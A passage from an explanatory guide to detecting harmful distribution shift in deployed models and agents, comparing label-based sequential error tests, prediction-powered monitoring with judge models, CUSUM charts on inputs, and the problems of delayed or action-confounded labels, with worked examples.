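Podkopaev and Ramdas test the error rate directly. Their method computes a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began and an upper bound on the error before deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a permitted margin. The bounds hold however often the team checks them. The method needs labels (the right answers) for at least some cases, but these can arrive late and in batches.

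Amoukou and colleagues tried to detect harmful shifts without needing labels after deployment. They trained a second model to estimate the first model's error from the input alone, then tracked the share of inputs with a high estimated error. The second model was poor at predicting the size of errors but good enough at identifying difficult cases. On the four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, it detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

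This method suits cases where difficult inputs look different from easy ones. It would probably miss a stale price, because a stale price looks like any other price and gets the same estimated error as before.

A compromise is to combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. Suppose a judge model marks 20% of 1,500 answers as wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 24% wrong, where the judge had marked only 18%. The judge was six points too low on those 100, so the corrected estimate for the 1,500 is 26%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on this correction. The test gives the automatic labels less weight when they have agreed poorly with human ones, so a bad judge slows detection but doesn't push the false alarm rate above its limit.

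Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 automatic ones at each step. From step 200, they added questions that the model couldn't answer, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The test that combined both kinds of label signalled at about step 500, compared with about 530 for a test that used only the human labels. With GPT-4.1 as the automatic labeller, the combined test signalled at about step 450, still about 170 steps after the breach.

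Such delays arise partly because these tests give a stronger guarantee than a chart with a finite ARL0. They limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, to 25% in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They also average all errors since monitoring began, so a long good record hides a recent decline. If a model is wrong 10% of the time for a year and then 30% of the time, the average takes another 17 weeks to pass 15%. A CUSUM avoids this because good readings can't lower its total below zero.

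*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, from the documentation of the software package glide, describes a simulated assistant that has 100 conversations a week, 20 of which people review. The rate of made-up answers starts at 28% and climbs after about week 15. It passes the permitted 30% in week 18, but the average since launch doesn't pass that level until week 25, and the alarm comes in week 38. By then about 55% of answers contain something made up. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM of the same weekly estimates would signal about ten weeks sooner.

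The tutorial's main point still stands. Repeating an ordinary significance test every week is a bad alternative. The weekly test gave four false alarms in 50 weeks on a simulated stream with no drift.

### Why chart inputs anyway

Labels often arrive late, and sometimes they never arrive. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) consider a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. If a patient does not return, this can be confirmed only after the 30 days are over. A CUSUM on the example feed needs no labels and takes about 10 hours to detect a one-sigma shift.

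Labels can also mislead when people act on a model's predictions. If the model predicts that a patient will return, a doctor may arrange a follow-up appointment that prevents it, and the correct warning then looks like a mistake. Similarly, if staff cancel every order that an agent flags as possible fraud, nobody learns which of those orders were genuine. Feng and colleagues show that ignoring this effect biases the usual measures of accuracy, so a monitor based on them can give false alarms or miss a real decline.

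Input charts also narrow the search for a cause, whereas a rising error rate could come from the model, the prompt, the users or any of the agent's sources.

The two approaches work well together if the team saves most of its human labelling for when an input chart signals. Suppose the agent normally gets 5% of answers wrong, and the chart for one feed signals. People then check 100 recent answers that used the feed, and treat 10 or more wrong answers as evidence of harm. This gives them about a 3% chance of a false alarm if the error rate is still 5%, and a 94% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The answers have to come from after the estimated start of the shift, because including older ones would make a rise in errors harder to detect.
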